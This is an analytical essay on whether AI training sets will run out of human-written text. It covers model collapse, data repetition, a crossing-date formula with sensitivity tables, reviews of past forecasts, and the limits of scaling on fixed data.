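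This argument assumes that generated text replaces human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the human text and adding the generated text to it. In the example, the document about the plant then stays in every training set, although human writing falls to a tenth of the total after developers add nine batches of generated text, each as large as the human text.

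Kim and colleagues point out that the comparisons in that reply didn't use equal compute or equal amounts of data, so they can't show whether adding generated text is better than repeating the original. Their own experiment is stronger evidence because the best model without generated text already used the number of passes over the original text that worked best. They also think collapse didn't occur because the original text was mixed in.

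Mandal and colleagues trained many more generations, with each saved copy of their model learning from the previous one for dozens of rounds, and the combined predictions improved. But every round also included the human text, and the copies learned from full sets of probabilities instead of sampled sentences, so rare possibilities were less likely to vanish. Their result shows that learning from an earlier model isn't harmful in itself, but it is weaker evidence about training on a web where nobody knows which pages are machine-written.

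A developer with a good archive of human writing therefore has little reason to expect model collapse to make training on generated text fail. Diminishing returns are a more likely limit. Villalobos and colleagues cite studies in which repeated training on generated text helped less and less, or made models worse.

### Mathematics, code and ordinary prose

Generated text can add new information when something other than the model checks it. A model can write 1,000 attempts at a programming problem, and a test program can discard the ones that fail. The attempts that pass contain new information about which approaches work. The same method works for mathematical proofs that a computer can check and for games with clear rules.

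Villalobos and colleagues give two examples of systems that learned from generated data. AlphaZero learned its games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned only from generated attempts at geometry problems. In such fields, the amount of training text depends mainly on compute and the supply of problems, so it makes little sense to estimate it as a fixed multiple of human text.

Most prose has no such test, because a program can't reliably decide whether a history of a war is accurate or a character in a novel is convincing. Developers can ask another model to judge, but that model learned from the same kind of text and may share the first model's mistakes. Villalobos and colleagues consider it unclear whether success with generated text in fields where answers can be checked will carry over to natural language.

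Some evidence suggests that code can replace part of the prose in a training set. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens of web text mixed with Python code. Code could make up half of the tokens without lowering the average score on language tasks, but beyond half the average dropped quickly. Scores on two of the tasks jumped as soon as they added any code.

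"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" suggests doubling the data with code and then training on everything four times, which would give eight times as many useful tokens. Public archives don't contain enough code to do this for the whole web. They hold only about 1 to 4 trillion tokens of distinct code, compared with about 100 trillion tokens of usable web text. Developers would need to generate the missing code and test it. Even then, the paper's experiment suggests that code could at most double the total before language skills suffer.

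### A reasonable multiplier

A reasonable estimate is that repetition and rewriting make the effective stock about 4 times the usable human text, with a plausible range of 2 to 8 times. The table applies these values to 100 trillion usable tokens, roughly what remains of the indexed web after a 20% quality cut.

| | Multiplier | Effective stock (trillions of tokens) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
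| Low | 2 | 200 | Two passes, with little gain from any other method |
| Central | 4 | 400 | Six to eight passes, with rewritten text in place of some repeats |
| High | 8 | 800 | Strong regularization works at web scale, and developers have the compute for it |

The low value is the safest, since a second pass was worth almost as much as fresh text in every careful comparison. The central value lies between the gains of 3.3 and 4.6 measured directly for compute-optimal and fivefold overtrained models. There would also be enough compute for the repetition it requires, since a run of 10²⁹ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would process about 580 trillion tokens, or nearly six passes over 100 trillion.

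To get the high value, a developer would have to combine a gain of 3.3 from repetition with the 2.1 that Kim and colleagues measured for strong weight decay, for a combined gain of about 7. Hidden tokens or rewriting could add a little more. Both gains come from small models, and Kim and colleagues used far more compute per token than any developer could apply to the whole web.

Better training methods could raise the multiplier. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year. Some of that drop probably comes from models learning more from each token, but they don't know how much, so it would be wrong to multiply the effective stock by 2.5 each year. Better selection of text seems less promising. In one study they cite, it helped about as much as enlarging the dataset by 20%.

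The multiplier also depends on how strictly developers filter. A developer that keeps only 30 trillion tokens would need about 19 passes to fill the same 10²⁹ FLOP run, well past the point where ordinary repetition stops helping. It could do better by accepting some of the pages it had rejected. The largest multipliers therefore shouldn't be combined with the largest estimates of usable text, because compute would run out. They also shouldn't be combined with the smallest estimates, because the model would overfit unless regularization worked far better at that scale than anyone has yet shown.

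## When do the two lines cross, and which assumption moves the date most?

An effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens is roughly twelve times as large as the biggest training set that any developer disclosed in 2026. The stock grows slowly, while training sets have often doubled in size in a year. The crossing date, when projected training sets equal the effective stock, depends on how large the gap is now and how fast it closes.

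### The crossing-time formula

Let S be the effective stock today, D the size of the largest training set, g the stock growth rate and G the demand growth factor. After t years, the stock is S × (1 + g)^t and the training set is D × G^t. The two are equal when

S × (1 + g)^t = D × G^t

Dividing both sides by D × (1 + g)^t and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S/D) / (ln G − ln(1 + g))

The top of the fraction is the size of the gap, and the bottom is the speed at which it closes. Because the gap appears only as a logarithm, doubling the stock always delays the crossing by the same amount of time, whether the stock goes from 100 to 200 trillion tokens or from 500 to 1,000 trillion. If G is no larger than 1 + g, the gap never closes.

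### A base case from April 2024

Meta released Llama 3, with a training set of about 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens and the growth of training sets at 2.4-fold a year. The stock was then 20 times as large as the training set. If people wrote nothing new, the crossing would come after

ln 20 / ln 2.4 = 3.00 / 0.875 ≈ 3.4 years

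or in late 2027. The table changes one input at a time and keeps g at zero except where it says otherwise. Most of the values come from the published ranges, but growth of 20 or 50% a year is far above any estimate.

| Input changed | New value | Years to the crossing | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.4 | Late 2027 |
| Stock growth rate, g | 5% | 3.6 | Late 2027 |
| | 10% | 3.8 | Early 2028 |
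| | 20% | 4.3 | Mid-2028 |
| | 50% | 6.4 | Late 2030 |
| Effective stock, S | 100 trillion | 2.2 | Mid-2026 |
| | 1,000 trillion | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| Demand growth factor, G | 1.86 | 4.8 | Early 2029 |
| | 3.0 | 2.7 | Early 2027 |
| | 3.7 | 2.3 | Mid-2026 |

New writing hardly moves the date. Varying g, the annual growth rate of the usable web, across the whole published range of 0 to 10% moves the crossing by only five months. Even a g of 50% would delay it by only three years.

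Villalobos and colleagues make the same point with a different comparison. If the stock of text grew by 20% a year instead of 10% for a decade, it would end up about 0.4 orders of magnitude larger. Training sets have grown by 0.38 orders of magnitude every year, so the extra text would cover about one more year of their growth.

The size of the stock and the growth of training sets both matter much more. If the two vary independently over their published ranges, uncertainty about the stock accounts for around 70% of the variance in the crossing date in this base case. In 2024, a better estimate of the amount of text on the web would have improved the forecast more than a better estimate of how fast training sets grow.

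### When new writing starts to matter

These results depend on fast growth in demand. The next table shows how many years it would take the lines to cross if demand grew more slowly, again assuming a stock 20 times the size of the training set.

| G | g = 0 | g = 5% | g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| 1.3 | 11.4 | 14.0 | 17.9 |
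| 1.1 | 31 | 64 | Never |

When training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, raising g from 0 to 1% delays the crossing by about two weeks. When they grow 1.3-fold a year, the same change delays it by more than five months, and raising g from 0 to 10% delays it by six and a half years. If demand slows this much, the amount people write has a substantial effect on the crossing date.

Growth this slow is plausible. The largest disclosed text set grew by only about 1.4-fold a year between Llama 3's release and October 2026, because no developer has disclosed a larger one than Qwen3's since April 2025.

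### Restarting the count in October 2026

The new starting point is DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set, the largest disclosed in 2026. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* puts it at 33 trillion tokens. Lockwood's *MAI-1* reports 30 trillion for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1.

*Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists an older, higher figure of about 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, though not all of those tokens are text. In November 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the largest disclosed total was about 23 trillion (newsletter quoted in Willison, 2024). That total was for Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens and then another 5.5 trillion. The record therefore rose quickly until the spring of 2025 and has not moved in the 18 months since.

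Some developers base the size of their training set on what others have used, not on how much text exists. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model whose first training phase was planned at about 20 trillion tokens, with Llama 3's 15 trillion as a yardstick. This is another reason to be careful about treating disclosed sizes as a sign of how much usable text is left.

The starting size has only a modest effect. Using 27 or 40 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion moves the crossing by about four months in either direction. The gap of about a fifth between the tokenizer in *Motif 3* and its rivals would move it about as much.

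With a central effective stock of 400 trillion tokens, a G of 1.9 and a g of 5%, the calculation is

ln(400/33) / (ln 1.9 − ln 1.05) = 2.49 / 0.593 ≈ 4.2 years

This puts the crossing in late 2030. The table shows how that date changes when one input varies over its plausible range and the other two stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Years to the crossing | Crossing date | Difference |
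|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth factor, G | 2.6 to 1.4 | 2.8 to 8.7 | Mid-2029 to mid-2035 | 5.9 years |
| Effective stock, S | 200 to 800 trillion | 3.0 to 5.4 | Late 2029 to early 2032 | 2.3 years |
| Stock growth rate, g | 1 to 10% | 3.9 to 4.6 | Late 2030 to spring 2031 | 7 months |

The growth of training sets, G, now moves the date by far the most. Its plausible range is wider than the one Villalobos and colleagues used and includes much lower values, where small changes in G have large effects. Lowering G from 1.9 to 1.4 delays the crossing by four and a half years, while raising it to 2.6 brings the crossing forward by only a year and a half. The uncertainty therefore leaves much more room for a late crossing than for an early one.

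The lines would cross in late 2028 if all three inputs took the values that bring the crossing earliest, and at the end of 2039 if all three took the values that delay it most. Neither combination is likely, but the calculation allows any date between the two.

The slowdown in disclosed training-set sizes has moved the expected crossing from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the 2024 inputs and the stock of text growing at 5% a year (g), the crossing was 3.6 years away in April 2024. Two and a half years later, it is 2.8 years away if we keep the same growth rates, enlarge the 2024 stock by 5% a year, and start from a training set of 33 trillion tokens.

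### If the largest training sets are secret

The starting size could be well above 33 trillion tokens, since the companies with the largest training runs mostly don't publish the sizes of their training sets. Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4 implies about 41 trillion tokens, or 91 trillion if the model was overtrained fivefold.

If the largest secret training set had 41 trillion tokens in July 2025 and grew 1.9-fold a year from then on, it would match the stock in the spring of 2029. If it had 91 trillion, it would do so in late 2027, three years earlier than the estimate based on disclosed sets. Nobody outside these companies can rule this out. Both token counts are estimated from compute, though, and some of that compute may have gone to reinforcement learning.

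### What if growth slows along the way?

The formula holds G constant until the crossing, but growth would probably slow as the remaining text became harder to find, worse in quality or more expensive.

Suppose training sets grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with the logarithm of the growth factor shrinking by a fifth each year. If nobody wrote anything new, training sets would catch up with the stock of text in almost seven years, compared with just under four if they kept growing 1.9-fold a year. If the stock grows by 5% a year, they never catch up. They reach about 91% of the stock after 12 years, and then that share falls.

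If the slowdown is gradual, developers might therefore have less text than they would like for years without any training set ever matching the stock.

### The published dates

In the summary published with their revised paper, Villalobos and colleagues give a median crossing date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The formula reproduces that median if it starts, as they do, from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 instead of 15 trillion. The stock is then 30 times as large as the training set, and at a g of 5% the lines cross after 4.1 years.

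Uncertainty about S and G accounts for only part of the interval's width. Drawing both at random from their published ranges gives an 80% interval about two and a half years wide, less than half the published width. Much of the rest probably comes from the compute-based half of the projection, in which demand for text slows after about 2030.

Overtraining makes the lines cross sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they overtrained fivefold, and by 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold. Fivefold overtraining takes 2.2 times as much text, which brings the crossing about a year closer if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. Hundredfold overtraining takes ten times as much text and brings it 2.8 years closer.

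Overtraining also lowers the training compute at which demand reaches the stock. Without it, that happens at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Fivefold overtraining uses the same amount of text with a fifth of the compute, or 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, partly because the stock is slightly smaller a year earlier.

These dates come from a chart of three policies that maximize a developer's profit. The remaining policy, which is close to compute-optimal, appears to give 2030, two years later than the main estimate. Fivefold overtraining brings the crossing forward by three years relative to 2030, compared with one year relative to the main estimate. The formula supports the one-year shift as long as demand is still growing quickly.

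Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text would delay the crossing by about a year and a half. Adding their estimates for closed platforms and instant messages to the indexed web makes the raw stock about 4.5 times as large. At their growth rates, the formula gives a slightly longer delay of 1.8 years. At a G of 1.9, the delay would be two and a half years. These delays assume that one developer could get all of the private text and that it is as useful as web text, and neither is likely.

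### Repetition counts on only one side

Villalobos and colleagues count a page in a training set once, however often the model sees it, but they compare the size of training sets with a stock of text that they have multiplied by two to five to allow for repetition.

The two lines cannot literally cross, because a training set drawn from the web cannot contain more distinct tokens than the web does. If the web has 100 trillion usable tokens, a developer could train on 400 trillion only by repeating the same text at least four times, which would increase the number of tokens processed without enlarging the training set.

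The comparison makes more sense if D stands for the amount of fresh text a developer wants. While text was plentiful, most developers made only a few passes over their data, so the amount they collected fairly measured how much they wanted. The compute-based projection also fits this reading, since its formula counts every token the model processes. It is reasonable to compare that demand with a stock that allows for repetition.

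On this reading, developers run out of unused text well before the crossing. If the largest training set starts at 33 trillion tokens and grows 1.9-fold a year, it would contain all 100 trillion usable tokens, plus what people had added by then, in the second half of 2028. Developers would then meet growing demand by repeating text for another 2.3 years, until late 2030. With the published inputs, they would run out of unused text around the start of 2027, more than a year before the median crossing date.

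Between those two dates, the number of tokens seen would keep nearly doubling every year, but the training set itself would grow by only about 5% a year. If the forecast is right, disclosed training-set sizes should therefore level off a little above 100 trillion tokens, so their failure to reach 400 trillion would not contradict it.

Disclosed sizes can also overstate the amount of distinct human text, because they may include repeats or generated text. Tramel lists 6 trillion tokens for the open model OLMo 2 32B, but its developers made 1.5 passes over the data, so the distinct text was about 4 trillion tokens. Trinity Large's 17-trillion-token training set includes over 8 trillion tokens that its developers generated. If half of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens were repeated or generated, the supply of distinct human text would last 14 months longer, until late 2029.

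### A fixed cut for quality

Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text counts in full and the rest doesn't count at all. They use the same cutoff every year, although developers would probably loosen their filters if data ran short.

If training sets grow 1.9-fold a year (G) and the stock of text grows 5% a year (g), keeping 40% of deduplicated text instead of 20% doubles the stock and delays the crossing by 14 months. Keeping all of it would delay the crossing by 2.7 years, which is an upper limit because much of that text is useless for training. Strict filters make the lines cross sooner because they leave only 20 to 46 trillion usable tokens. If repetition and rewriting multiply that by four, the lines would cross between the spring of 2028 and the autumn of 2029.

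The quality cut and the gain from repetition also depend on each other, although the model multiplies them as if they were independent. A developer who can train on more tokens can either add a page that the filter rejected or repeat one that it accepted. In the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, another pass over good text falls to half the value of fresh text after about eleven repeats, or after two with the lower of their two fitted constants. From then on, adding a rejected page is the better choice if a language model learns more than half as much from it as from a fresh good page.

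The best quality threshold should therefore fall as developers repeat their text more often. This means the usable stock has no single size, so a flat or gently rising line on a chart makes the limit look sharper than it is.

Some evidence supports a firm cut. In one of the filtering experiments that Villalobos and colleagues rely on, training on the rest of the text was no better than repeating the best tenth. It is less clear that this would hold for a developer who had already repeated that tenth many times.

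A fixed quality cutoff also leaves out a loss that begins before the lines cross. Developers tend to use the best text first, so the text they add as a training set grows from 33 to 100 trillion tokens is worse on average than the text already in it. Tripling the set would then improve a model by less than the scaling formula predicts. A forecast with a fixed cutoff can therefore overestimate how much models improve before the crossing. It can also put the crossing too early, because developers can lower their standards.

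### Growth after the crossing

Once demand reaches the effective stock, the supply of human text can grow only at rate g. The table continues the central case from late 2030, when the effective stock would be about 490 trillion tokens. It compares the stock with the amount developers would want if demand kept growing 1.9-fold a year.

| Years after the crossing | Effective human text (trillions of tokens) | Text wanted (trillions of tokens) | Wanted relative to available |
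|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 490 | 1.0× |
| 1 | 520 | 930 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 540 | 1,800 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 570 | 3,400 | 5.9× |
| 5 | 630 | 12,000 | 19× |

Before the lines cross, training sets double in 13 months at a G of 1.9. Afterwards, the human text in them would take 14 years to double at a g of 5%, seven years at 10% and 70 years at 1%. The growth rate of writing hardly affects the date of the crossing, but after that date it determines how fast the human text in training sets can grow.

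This would also change how much compute developers could use while following the 20-to-1 rule. Under that rule, training compute grows with the square of the amount of text, so 5% more text a year supports only about 10% more compute. The compute used in the largest runs has recently grown about fivefold a year.

In the central case, each doubling of the effective stock delays the crossing by about 14 months, whether the doubling comes from private messages, looser filters or better training methods. To delay it by ten years, developers would need more than eight doublings, or a source that grows as fast as demand. The most plausible source of that kind is generated text that can be reliably checked, as in mathematics and programming.

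Developers could also use the extra compute to train larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculate the effect for a fixed 300 trillion tokens, using the loss formula with corrected values from a later replication. The gain equals up to two further orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but requires two to three orders of magnitude more compute.

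The loss formula shows why the gain stops there. In a compute-optimal run, if the two exponents are equal, the limited size of the model and the limited amount of text each account for half of the reducible loss. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the half that comes from model size. Since the reducible loss of compute-optimal models falls as compute to the power 0.15, halving it would normally take

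2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100

times as much compute, which is the two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and colleagues found.

Undertraining could keep progress going for an estimated three to six years after the crossing, at a falling rate, before progress levels off. If compute grew fivefold a year, a 100- to 1,000-fold increase would take about three to four years. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent growth in the supply of chips, the same increase would take five to seven and a half years, and the crossing would also come later.

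## How have earlier forecasts held up?

The crossing date of 2028 comes from the second version of the forecast. In the first version, from October 2022, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the best text by about 2024. The largest training sets reached the predicted size that year, but developers found more text that was good enough, and the sets kept growing.

### The 2022 forecast

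The first version estimated the stocks of high-quality and low-quality text separately. Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for a scientific paper, years of editing for a Wikipedia article, or upvotes for a web page shared on Reddit. The low-quality stock covered nearly everything people write online, and one of their five models of that stock also included recorded speech.

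The high-quality estimate was based on the makeup of three existing training collections. Books, papers and code made up 30 to 50% of a typical collection, and about half was web text. The estimate started with an estimated word count for all digitized books, papers and public code, then scaled that total up to a full collection. This method counted web text only in proportion to the books, papers and code, however much web text existed.

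| | High-quality text | Low-quality text |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in 2022 (trillions of words) | 9 (4.6–17) | 740 (69–71,000) |
| Yearly growth | 4–5%, like the world economy | About 7%, mostly from new internet users |
| Used up, if training sets keep their past growth rate | Mid-2024 (2023–2025) | 2032 (2028–2039) |
| Used up, if training sets follow compute | Early 2024 (2023–2025) | 2040 (2034–2048) |

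The range for low-quality text spans a factor of 1,000 because the amount available depends on who collects it. Villalobos and colleagues thought a single company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record messages, phone calls and video meetings.

The paper's abstract gives "likely before 2026" as the date when high-quality text will run out, while the medians in its results are in 2024. Epoch AI's later summary uses the medians, and most press reports use the abstract's date. Fortune (2024) described a "2026 cutoff". The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that AI could exhaust the text "as soon as 2026", which treats the abstract's latest likely date as the earliest.

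The paper's own round numbers fit the later date better. The largest training set then had 2 trillion words, and training sets were growing 1.7-fold a year. With a stock of 9 trillion words growing by 4.5% a year, the crossing formula puts the crossing 3.1 years later, at about the end of 2025.

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary for Epoch AI's website, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) called their own assumptions unrealistic because they left out any major improvement in how efficiently models use data. They put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%. That figure is the geometric mean of answers from a poll of some of Epoch AI's staff.

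### Why the date moved to 2028

Two findings from 2023 account for most of the change. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could beat a hand-picked collection, which removed the reason for limiting web text to half of the total. Villalobos and colleagues therefore raised their estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that models could train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

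Multiplying the old stock of about 10 trillion tokens by these factors gives 100 to 250 trillion. The revised estimate is 300 trillion, so the rest must come from the new way of counting web pages. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold larger stock delays the date when they match it in size by 1.8 years, and repetition adds another 0.8 to 1.8 years. Together, these delays make up most of the four-year shift.

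Almost all of the additional text was already on the web in 2022, but researchers had since decided it was useful. Villalobos and colleagues partly anticipated this when they wrote in 2022 that their forecast could be wrong if people found better ways to extract good text from low-quality sources.

The 2022 version of "Will we run out of data?" was wrong about the limit on training data, but it predicted well when training sets would reach that size. Its estimate of nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, which Llama 3's training set passed in April 2024. A year later, Qwen3's training set had 36 trillion tokens, well above the top of the 2022 range, about 21 trillion.

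### Nostalgebraist's argument

A few months before the 2022 forecast, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications* that text, not model size, limited language models. According to the loss formula and constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, making DeepMind's Gopher infinitely large would lower its loss by only 0.05, while training it on unlimited text would lower it by 0.25. Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and almost five times the text, improved on Gopher's loss by nearly 0.06.

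Epoch AI later found that these constants fit the original data poorly. Its corrected values reduce Gopher's text term to about 0.13, still more than twice the model-size term. The argument still holds, although the advantage of adding text is smaller than it seemed.

Nostalgebraist also estimated how much good text existed. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the estimate implied that compute-optimal models could become at most 1.6 times as large as Chinchilla. A model of that size would have about 112 billion parameters and be trained on 2.2 trillion tokens. Less than two years after the estimate, Llama 3's training set contained nearly seven times that many tokens.

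The advice to train on more text has held up much better than the estimate of supply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Chinchilla's 70 billion, but DeepSeek trained it on about 24 times as much text. Model size has still mattered, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total.

### Claims that the text had already run out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start Safe Superintelligence, said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "we have achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (quoted in PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?*, 2025). He compared training data to fossil fuels and argued that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet", according to The Decoder. He expected progress to come from AI agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers a question.

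Sutskever offered an analogy, without a count of tokens or evidence that anyone had already used all the good text. People write perhaps 1.3 trillion tokens of high-quality text a year, so it isn't literally true that there will be no more data. But that is very little for developers who want to double their training sets every year, so his point about growth agrees with the forecast.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, took the opposite view in November 2025, writing in a post that there were "no walls in sight" after a large improvement between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 (quoted in Tramel, 2026, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*). The improvement doesn't show that Google found more text, because models can improve for other reasons and Google doesn't publish the size of its training sets.

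Elon Musk went much further in January 2025, claiming that AI training had exhausted human knowledge. In an interview with Mark Penn streamed on X, he said that this "happened basically last year", according to Fortune (2025). Nairametrics (2025) quotes him as saying that developers had "run out of the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos."

Musk's claim is inconsistent with the available numbers. The largest training sets disclosed by the end of 2024 were less than a twentieth of the estimated 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web. Anthropic had only begun buying and scanning millions of printed books that year. Musk's company, xAI, may have had a larger, undisclosed training set, but it would have needed one more than 20 times the size of the largest disclosed set to cover the indexed web, even before counting books and video. Musk did not reply to Fortune's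 request for comment.

Fortune described Epoch AI's forecast as slightly more conservative than Musk's claim, but the forecast's median was four years later than Musk's date, enough time for training sets to grow 33-fold at the forecast's rate. Fortune also gave the forecast range as 2028 to 2032, although the actual range starts in 2026. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects both Musk's and Sutskever's claims, and notes that developers have built almost all language models with data from the public web.

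Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative's audits, made a more modest claim, with better evidence. He told Nature in December 2024 that he strongly suspected the shortage was already starting to affect developers. His team had measured how quickly important sites were closing to crawlers, although a developer with older copies of their pages would lose little.

### Testing the 2024 projection

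Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a new estimate of the text stock since June 2024, so the 2024 projection is still the one to test. The ten issues of its *Gradient Updates* from late May to late August 2026 are mostly about compute, finance, benchmarks and AI research, and none has a title about the supply of text.

The result depends on where the projection starts. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which was unusually many for the time. Epoch AI lists 7 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and 9 trillion for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, both from June 2024. Villalobos and colleagues start from 10 trillion. The table shows projections from 10 and 15 trillion, using Villalobos and colleagues' central growth rate and the bottom of their 95% interval. All sizes are in trillions of tokens.

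| | April 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Llama 3, growing 2.4-fold a year | 15 | 36 | 86 |
| From Llama 3, growing 1.9-fold a year | 15 | 29 | 54 |
| From 10 trillion, growing 2.4-fold a year | 10 | 24 | 58 |
| From 10 trillion, growing 1.9-fold a year | 10 | 19 | 36 |
| Largest disclosed text set so far | 15 | 36 | 36 |

Starting from Llama 3, the projection was exactly right for the first year and 2.4 times too high in the second. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, it was too low for the first year and 1.6 times too high in the second. With the 10-trillion-token start, the record is just at the bottom of the projected range, so the projection has not clearly failed. The range also covers only uncertainty about the average growth rate, and the largest single training set could easily be further from the projection. The projected size has kept rising since April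 2026 without a new record.

Even the exact match in 2025 is less impressive than it looks, because the projection is for human text and Qwen3's training set also includes generated text. Tramel puts the generated text in the trillions of tokens. If it were 6 trillion, for example, the set would contain 30 trillion tokens of human text, 2.0 times as much as Llama 3's.

Over a longer period, the size of the largest training set has grown 1.9-fold a year, which is between the rates published in the first version of the forecast (1.7-fold) and the second (2.4-fold). The largest set had 2 trillion words, or about 2.5 trillion tokens, in October 2022, and the largest now has 36 trillion tokens.

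### What the shortfall could mean

Training sets may have fallen short of the forecast because more text wasn't worth the compute. In that case, the estimate of the stock could be right, and training sets would take longer than forecast to match it. But if developers stopped at about 36 trillion tokens because they couldn't find more good text, the usable stock must be much smaller than the roughly 100 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues' central values imply before repetition, and training sets have nearly matched it already.

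Estimates from Tramel, who works on synthetic data at NVIDIA, point to a shortage. He puts the yield from filtering Common Crawl at about 15 trillion tokens, and says licensed forums, news, books and academic writing could add 1 to 3 trillion. The total is only half the size of Qwen3's training set, so developers would already be filling the rest with text from other sources, repeats or generated text. His estimate may be too low, because Essential-Web alone has 24 trillion tokens, even if some are duplicates.

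There is also evidence that better text helps more than additional text. In one comparison that Tramel cites, a model trained on 23 billion tokens from BeyondWeb, a collection that includes rewritten web pages, was as accurate as one trained on 180 billion tokens from RedPajama. A developer who could reduce the amount of text needed by anything like that factor of eight would have little reason to collect more ordinary web pages. But the test used less than a hundredth as much text as the largest training sets, and RedPajama is a weak baseline because it leaves much of the filtering to its users.

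The timing fits developers moving compute to reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced o1, which relied more on reinforcement learning, in September 2024, and the record for disclosed text has not risen since April 2025. But developers may have made that move partly because they expected text to run short. willdepue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that developers will soon reach the limits of public text and that reinforcement learning "bought us reprieve" by using mathematics and coding tasks that a program can grade.

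The projection could also still be right for training sets whose sizes aren't public, since the compute estimate for Grok 4 is consistent with a training set as large as the old trend predicts.

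## What would a shortage of text do to forecasts of AI progress?

If text ran short, developers could still use more compute to train larger models on the text they had. According to the loss formula, this could reduce the loss by only a limited amount, and that limit does not depend on how much text they had.

### Larger models on the same text

In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

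the second term depends on model size and the third on the amount of text. Making a model 1% larger costs as much compute as training it on 1% more text. In a compute-optimal run, the two changes must also lower the loss equally, since otherwise the developer could do better by shifting compute from one to the other. This means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The model-size term is therefore β/(α + β) of the reducible loss. An infinitely large model would remove that share and leave the rest, α/(α + β). When text is plentiful, the reducible loss falls as compute to the power αβ/(α + β). Enlarging the model on fixed text can therefore never be worth more than

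K = ((α + β)/α)^((α + β)/(αβ))

times as much compute with plentiful text. A, B, E and D all cancel out, so K is the same for 1 trillion tokens as for 400 trillion.

With the published exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, K is 1.82 to the power 6.51, or about 50. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in those exponents. They recovered 240 of the original training runs from a chart, reading each run's loss from the color of its dot, and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Its formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the refit implies about 20. The refitted exponents, 0.348 for α and 0.366 for β, give a K of 56. Raising both by their standard error of 0.02 gives 45, and lowering both by the same amount gives 72.

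The "up to two additional orders of magnitude" that Villalobos and colleagues report is therefore about 1.7, rounded up. The simpler calculation that gives a factor of 100 treats α and β as equal but uses an exponent from a fit in which they differ.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a 56-fold increase takes two and a half years. The improvement that such an increase brings with plentiful text takes much longer on fixed text. By the refitted formula, a 10-fold increase in compute on fixed text improves a model as much as a 6.4-fold increase with plentiful text. A 100-fold increase is equivalent to a 19-fold one, and a 1,000-fold increase to a 34-fold one. Developers would need more than four years to increase compute 1,000-fold, and on fixed text they would make about as much progress as in two years with plentiful text.

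All of this extrapolates far beyond the original runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens. The crossing is expected at around 800 times that amount. For a compute-optimal model trained on 400 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss only about 0.02 above the floor of 1.82, which is less than the floor's standard error of 0.03. The formula can be used to compare training runs, but not to tell whether users would notice such a small improvement in predicting text.

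The limit also applies only to enlarging a single model, and Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble can beat a single model of any size. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, a 2026 survey, concludes that training a smaller model for longer on the same text can be as good a use of compute as enlarging the model.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) puts these choices into one scaling law. The law counts each token derived from the original text as a fraction of a fresh token, from zero if it is useless to one if it is just as informative. Depending on the run, the main limit on progress is compute, data or model size. Methods that make derived tokens more useful could matter more than larger models, because doubling the effective text helps about as much as quadrupling compute, and the formula sets no fixed ceiling on effective text. The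 experiments used models with at most 600 million parameters.

### Text compared with power and chips

A shortage of text affects forecasts only if developers have enough power and chips for training runs that would use up the available text. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each of four inputs would allow by 2030.

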